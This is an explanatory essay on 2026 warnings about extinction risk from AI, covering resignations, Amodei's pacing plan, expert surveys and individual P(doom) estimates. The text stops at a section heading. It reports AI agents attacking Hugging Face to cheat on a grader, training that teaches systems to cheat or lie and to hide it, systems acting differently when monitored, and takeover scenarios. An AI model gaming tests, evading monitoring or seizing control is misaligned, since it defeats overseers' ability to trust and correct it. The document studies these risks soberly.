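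Hinton thought he needed to leave Google before speaking out, even though he was 75 and one of the most famous scientists in his field. A young employee would have put more of their career at risk by speaking out.

### Coxon's resignation

The next wave of individual warnings came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test graded them and to cheat on it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

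On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, two months before his shares would have vested. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that it had over 150 million views within two days.

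His most famous sentence is about what other people believe, based on what he had heard at work. It uses "could" and gives no probability. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. But he also said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a general claim about the people building AI. His famous sentence better fits his account of Anthropic, where he wrote that staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to develop advanced AI first.

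Coxon was more precise in later interviews, which International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, some years before the date by which he thought everyone might be dead. He told WIRED that his Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time".

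### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within 90 minutes. (Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want.) He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance of extinction within a decade, or by 2036, above 10 percent, but did not confirm the deadline Coxon had described.

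Samuel Marks works at Anthropic on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. He wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad" outcomes, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Constantin reports that Marks also said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

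Paul Christiano's support carried particular weight because he had written an influential AI safety paper with Dario Amodei in 2016 and had led safety at the US government's main AI agency. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This differs from Coxon's claim, because such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe but would not necessarily cause extinction.

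Zeteo's headline refers to nine experts warning that AI could kill us all very soon, but one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote further down the thread that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction". He did call the current pace "frankly terrifying". Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, came closer to Coxon's view. She called it a common sentiment among her peers and said there was no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of AI that improves itself.

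These replies are good evidence that some people who work on the most advanced systems, including senior people, sincerely fear that AI could kill everyone, but a poor guide to how many do. Employees who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to publicly dispute a post that tens of millions of people had read. Most of the company employees who replied worked at Anthropic, where, by Coxon's own account, the fear is most common.

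### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 38-page essay that he saw a "real danger" of damage to civilisation itself, but also that humanity was entering a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, gives two reasons for the change.

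Amodei pointed to two developments. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He conceded that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he distinguished the agents' behavior from their capabilities, which were rising quickly. He argued that a later swarm of agents that behaved no worse but was much more capable could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the damage could grow from there.

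Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
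- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. He is not asking companies to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

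Amodei also argues that the pause thousands of people requested in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time, he argues, were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about research, but the signers of the pause letter also wanted auditors, regulators and shared safety protocols, some of which Amodei was now proposing himself. These take years to set up, and work on them could have begun without a more powerful model.

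Other company heads replied within hours. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Altman wrote the next day that he would welcome federal safety requirements, but that the companies could begin without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms to make this "more than just talk". He also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

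Altman's concrete promise concerned evaluators, who can show whether a company is keeping to a limit, but it did not set that limit. His reply is also much milder than his 2015 blog post and does not mention machines wiping out humanity.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the plan was not enough. According to SMARTmania, he thinks companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, since any of them could stop on its own.

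The disagreement with Irving is about what would happen if one company stopped. If its rivals carried on, superintelligence might arrive just a few months later, and more careless companies might build it, which is roughly the fear Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff. But if a leading company stopped and said why, governments might act and rivals might follow. Nobody knows which would happen, because no frontier AI company has stopped for good.

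### Turner in Delhi, Christiano in Toronto

The warnings continued in October and November, and several came from people who had left their jobs. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June, told the NDTV World Summit on 23 October that there was a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years. The tabloid site RadarOnline reports in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) that he compared parts of the industry to tobacco firms that lied about lung cancer. He also argued that AI systems may behave differently when they detect monitoring. If so, a system that passes its safety tests could still be dangerous in use.

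The most detailed individual warning came from Christiano's Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto that began on 9 November. He opened with the sentence he considered most important, that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as helpless as one person fighting the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Even if everyone survived, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.

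He had no model for calculating the risk and no set of similar past events to compare it to, so any figure was a subjective opinion. His own estimate was roughly 50 percent if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hoped the actual risk was much lower because they would not. He still called the risk under realistic policies "exceptionally high", and said that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die. Because cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, the remark, taken literally, puts the average listener's chance of being killed by AI at 20 percent or more.

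Christiano argued that the way companies train AI leads towards conflict. Training rewards high scores, so it produces systems that pursue high scores and will sometimes cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some systems learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thought the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take over completely.

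Christiano's short deadline comes from a separate argument about how fast AI is progressing. In his second lecture he cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems had done less than 2 percent of them acceptably a year before, and now did around 40 percent. He also thought that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), his estimate of the probability that progress would keep accelerating had risen in two months from a half to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. Companies hold most of the relevant information. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached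 a similar conclusion, but could not publish their results.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a material risk within 6 to 12 months on the first night and within 6 to 18 months on the second. Either way, he advised slowing down now. He considers this urgent partly because he fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back for safety, somebody could steal the system or the techniques behind it. On a podcast the same month, he called for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment were ready, according to thezvi's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

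### How company heads differ from their staff

Company heads can be as specific about timing as their staff. Amodei's timeline of 6 to 12 months is as short as any Christiano gave, and much shorter than the decade given by Hubinger and Turner. However, Amodei was talking about the internet being hijacked, while the other three were talking about everyone dying.

Remarks made at The Curve, an October conference in Berkeley where many sessions forbade naming the speakers, give some support to Coxon's claim that people talk more bluntly in private. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) quotes an employee of a major AI company who had just heard a rival's alignment plan and found it basically the same as his own company's. He said that both plans covered the next 14 months and that nobody had a reasonable plan after that. An unnamed company leader said that the Hugging Face attack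 had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control. Neither remark mentions extinction, and one attendee selected both, but the employee's remark is more alarming than anything in the company heads' public replies to Amodei.

People differ more in what they ask for. Amodei wants a controlled pace that preserves companies' commercial advantages and the United States' lead. Coxon goes further, suggesting "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which would halt the work that companies compete on. Christiano's pause comes close to this, although he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (he says he speaks only for himself). Hubinger and Wang, who still work at Anthropic, said in their posts that no adequate plan existed but did not call for their employer to stop.

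### Why some leave and others stay

Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists resignations going back to 2024, when researchers quit OpenAI over safety. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left with a public warning in 2026. Their reasons differed, and fear of extinction was not always the main one. Turner, whose job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, left after Google DeepMind permitted what the article calls "killer drones". Coxon said, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." Hinton left because he wanted to speak freely.

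Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on film after Coxon's resignation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk of extinction. He calls his own estimate of that risk "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. SMARTmania notes that Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are overrepresented, and that it had published only 12 of 22 interviews. The series is therefore evidence of the reasons people give for their views, but not of how common those views are.

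Nanda's reason depends on his working on safety. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may build the same system with less care, so someone who thinks the danger is very great can stay without contradicting himself. Coxon worked on making models more capable, and could not have said that this directly reduced the risk. To justify staying, he would have needed the argument he heard at Anthropic, that a responsible company has to win the race. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

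Down To Earth mentions another reason to keep building: nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without studying it, just as engineers cannot fully test a spacecraft on the ground. This seems right up to a point, and Amodei's remark about bacteria depends on it. But it justifies building systems only as fast as researchers can learn from them, and Amodei complained in September that the industry had begun to build them faster than that.

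Hinton's reason for leaving had become weaker by 2026, at least at Anthropic, where Hubinger, Marks and Wang all wrote under their own names, while employed there, that AI might kill everyone or do something comparably bad. But listeners may wonder whether an employee's salary affects their judgement. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised this herself in her interview with Palisade, telling viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

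## How likely experts say the outcome is

People who issue public warnings have chosen to speak, so their warnings can't show what a typical AI researcher thinks. Finding that out requires asking many researchers the same question, including those who have never mentioned extinction in public. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times since 2016.

In the latest survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome at 10 percent. Forecasters with good track records have given far lower figures, and several current and former employees of AI companies have given higher ones. Some of the gap between these figures reflects real disagreement, and some arises because people answered different questions.

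### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts released its newest survey results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published in 2023 in six leading AI conferences and journals. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

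In its main question, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across this question and two variants, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

A quarter of respondents put the likelihood at 1 percent or less, and some put it at 100 percent. The writer Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything.

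The question covers more than extinction, so the result means that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of something close to an existential catastrophe, not specifically of everyone dying.

The large gap between the median and the mean is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in percent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5 percent. The answers add up to 164, so the mean is 16.4 percent. Two people account for 120 of those points. If the most worried researcher's answer rose from 80 to 100 percent, the mean would rise by 2 points and the median wouldn't change.

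The median shows a typical researcher's estimate, but the mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researcher to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right. A one-in-ten chance that the researcher who said 80% is right adds 8 percentage points to that person's own estimate.

Earlier surveys asked similar questions of smaller or differently chosen groups:

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Worst outcome, as worded | Median |
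|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |

In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the share was between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the wording of the question. About 68 percent of respondents in 2023 thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

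The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Researchers probably did become more worried, but not twice as worried. Because people like round numbers, few answers lie between 5 and 10 percent, so the median can double when a small share of respondents change their answers. Among the invented researchers, if the two who said 5 percent now said 10, the median would double to 10 percent, while the mean would rise from 16.4 to 17.4.

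### How the wording changes the answer

In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports medians of 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for neutral, 10 for "on balance bad" and 5 for "extremely bad". The medians add up to 80 rather than 100 because each can come from a different person.

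The median expert in this survey gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5 percent chance, which means that at least half of the experts put the chance at 5 percent or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* wrongly describes the survey as one in which 5 percent of the experts predicted such an outcome.

By 2023, AI Impacts was asking about extinction-like outcomes in four ways, which Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One was the old question with five outcomes, and its median for the worst outcome was again 5 percent. The other three versions went to separate groups of respondents:

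| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The time limit lowered the mean a little, as expected, since some disasters might come later. But the answers went up in the third version, which names a cause. The third outcome can't be more likely than the first, because if people can't control AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have wiped them out. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each version got more than 600 answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, in many other settings.

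Researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do all human work depend even more on wording. In the December 2024 survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team had no clear explanation for it. If wording can shift researchers' dates by half a century, it's not surprising that it also shifts their estimates of the chance of extinction by a few percentage points.

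Other surveys ask about outcomes less severe than extinction, and journalists sometimes report the results alongside extinction figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses with no deaths. Severe damage to democracy or privacy also counted, according to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, from the news site IDM. An expert could therefore rate several of these risks above 10 percent and still think extinction was practically impossible.

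Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether a self-improving system could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent said this was very plausible and 33.3 percent said somewhat plausible. These answers don't convert into probabilities, because a person can consider an outcome plausible and still think it very unlikely.

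Portfolio cites a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their main one. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance some time in the future and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen this year. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, while under half were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

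### Who gets asked and who replies

Nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take a survey in December 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried researchers are in general. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a related complaint that AI Impacts framed its questions in a way that promoted the idea of an existential threat. People who share his view may not bother to finish the questionnaire.

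Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of this bias in 2024, after a critic commenting on the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them more, perhaps $100, to get a higher response rate. Christiano reasoned that if researchers who give at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 40 percent of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to about 20 percent of all the researchers invited.

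The same calculation works for the newer survey. Suppose that 26 of every 100 invited researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and that 15 percent of them reply, compared with 5 percent of the other 74. The survey would then receive 3.9 replies from the first group for every 3.7 from the second, so 51 percent of the answers would be at least 10 percent, which is what AI Impacts found. Lowering the share from a half to a quarter would be a big correction, but thousands of AI researchers would still hold this view.

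Christiano doubted that the bias was that strong, because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI, not danger. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that researchers' views on AI affected who responded within those groups.

The results probably depend more on who is invited to take the survey. People who study AI risk for a living are much more worried than people who build AI systems in universities. Astral Codex Ten describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which philosophers of AI and other speculative thinkers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at about 7 percent. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability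 of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

The AI Impacts survey probably has too few respondents from the companies whose systems cause the most concern. Portfolio reports that frontier AI companies publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws its sample from. Their staff know things that academics don't, but they may also have absorbed the views of the people around them. Nobody has surveyed a proper random sample of them on this question, so it isn't clear whether having too few of them raises or lowers the result.

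### Forecasters and AI experts argue it out

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has compared experts with superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, FRI held a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and read other teams' arguments. FRI offered rewards for persuading people as well as for accuracy.

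At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The two groups' estimates hardly converged over months of argument. IDM reports that the tournament put the risk "near 3 per cent", but this is the AI experts' figure alone.

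The failure may have occurred because participants had dozens of other questions to answer and were too busy to engage properly. In 2023 FRI therefore had 22 people discuss AI alone at greater length. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The median worried expert gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent.

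FRI asked both sides to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by about 1 percentage point. Both sides had apparently based their opinions on many assumptions, so no single discovery would overturn those opinions.

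The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period. When FRI asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried experts' was 40 percent. Some of this agreement came from the broader question, which counted a large fall in population and widespread misery as well as extinction. But the agreement also suggests that the sceptics mainly thought very powerful AI was a long way off, and that they might agree with the worried experts about what such AI could do.

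Recent evidence suggests that the sceptics underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued that general AI might arrive by 2030, though he found that his own forecasts had been too slow as well.

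These results are a reason to distrust a very low estimate that assumes slow progress. They are much weaker evidence about the chance that AI kills everyone once it is powerful, because there are no past cases to check those forecasts against.

FRI now runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions several times a year. In late spring 2026, FRI asked the panel for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which the Greek site Insider.gr carried, relied on the panel in concluding that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, but so would an event that killed 800 million people and left more than seven billion alive, so the panel's answer gives only an upper limit on how likely it thinks extinction is.

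### Asking the machines

Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. The economist Tim Harford points out that including the smaller disasters is useful because people can observe whether they happen. If the systems forecast these badly, nobody should trust their forecasts of the largest disasters.

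Harford reports that these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids, at 8.5 percent by 2050.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, five times each. The result was about 10 percent, the same as the human median in the newest survey. Language models learn from text that people have written, which includes a great deal about AI risk and probably some articles about the AI Impacts surveys themselves, so their answers shouldn't be counted as agreement from another 241 experts.

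### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views, whereas most surveys record people's probabilities without asking how they reached them. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written conference papers, and about 10 percent replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Only around ten were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

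The answers formed two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. They tend to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they want it built later or never.

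Experts in the two clusters might agree about everything current AI systems can do and still give very different probabilities of extinction. Arguing about the probabilities won't help them much, because they disagree about what kind of thing AI will become.

The clusters overlap, however. Field found that 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent but often hears it put at 50 percent could reasonably hold both views.

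Field also asked how well the experts knew some basic ideas from AI safety. About 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's example of the machine that fetches coffee. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research may be true for some people, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who think the subject is silly have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

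The study included an experiment that could have helped to settle this. Each participant read one of four short texts, which a computer assigned at random:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell
- an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

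The participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Those who read the warnings became very slightly more concerned, but the difference was not statistically significant. A good explanation should have had some effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but the experiment was so small that it could only have detected a large change. Only 87 people continued past the reading, around 22 for each text, and they read for less than five minutes.

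### What individuals mean by P(doom)

The term P(doom) uses the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. It remained half-joking jargon there until 2023, when the release of GPT-4 and the warnings that followed brought it into newspapers.

The figures below follow what each person said, instead of the single numbers that usually appear in lists of P(doom).

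| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None | September 2026 |
| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | None | October 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | "We all die" | None | People develop smarter-than-human AI | October 2026 |
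| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No percentage; "everyone dies" | Extinction | None | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None | None | March 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | September 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | People build powerful AI | April 2023 |
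| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | People build powerful AI | April 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Roughly 50% | AI takeover | Not given with the figure | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | November 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 1% | "Doom", undefined | None | None | December 2023 |

Only the first three figures are directly comparable. Hinton, Hubinger and Turner all gave unconditional estimates of the chance that everyone will die within about ten years, and they spoke within seven weeks of one another. Turner's estimate is about three times Hinton's.

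Irving's and Hinton's estimates may be consistent, even though Irving's is five times as high. Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that there was about a 50 percent chance that we all die "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". He gave no date, and he later explained that he was assuming somebody creates superintelligence. If a reader accepts his figure, thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving within a decade, and expects any resulting extinction to follow quickly, that reader should put the chance of extinction within the decade at 10 percent, the same as Hinton.

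Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives it as the argument of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, that everyone dies if a company builds superhuman AI with present methods. He could believe this and still be hopeful about humanity's chances, if he thought governments would prevent anyone from building it. (He is not known for being hopeful.)

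Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave an even higher figure, a 70 percent risk within three years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he was assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted his 70 percent, thought there was an even chance of regulation, and expected regulation to cut the risk to 10 percent would put the overall risk at 40 percent.

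Estimates depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated, even when they come from the same person. On a single day in 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future at more than twice the chance that most people would die. Lists of P(doom) estimates usually show the larger figure, rounded up to 50 percent, beside other people's estimates of extinction. Neither of his figures is an estimate of extinction, because either outcome could leave survivors.

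Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" is too vague for any event to show whether his 25 percent was a good estimate. LeCun never defined doom either, but this hardly matters if he thinks every bad outcome people might mean by it has a chance below 1 percent, because extinction is one of those outcomes.

Some of the most alarming statements contain no number. Christiano said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. "A reasonable chance" could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier. Most people in AI safety think such extreme risks are probably a few years away.

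A few people have shown how they reached their figures. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and in 2021 gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. These multiply to about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he had got "around, like, 20 percent" for a catastrophic outcome. He gave even odds that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and slightly better than even odds that the AI itself, or people using it, would then act against humanity. Those two numbers multiply to more than 25 percent, so he must have lowered the result for some other reason. The inputs are still subjective, but when the steps are shown, a reader can change an input that seems wrong and recalculate the total.

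Several of the figures also depend on one another. Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, so his estimate adds little to Hinton's. Hinton gave the BBC his 10 percent figure within days of Hubinger's post, for the same outcome over the same ten years. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has issued similar warnings.

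In June 2024, Hinton said that his own impression was a risk above 50 percent, but that he gave 10 to 20 percent after taking into account that other people were less worried. Averaging his lower figure with their estimates would therefore count their opinions twice.

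## The case for acting on the warnings

Someone who trusts none of these figures can still have a reason to act on the warnings. People who want governments to act usually rely on two arguments. The first is that many of the scientists who know most about AI think it could kill everyone, and an outsider who can't check their reasoning should give that some weight. The second is that ignoring a true warning would be far worse than heeding a false one, since it would lead to everyone's death rather than a loss of time and money.

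### Why outsiders should listen

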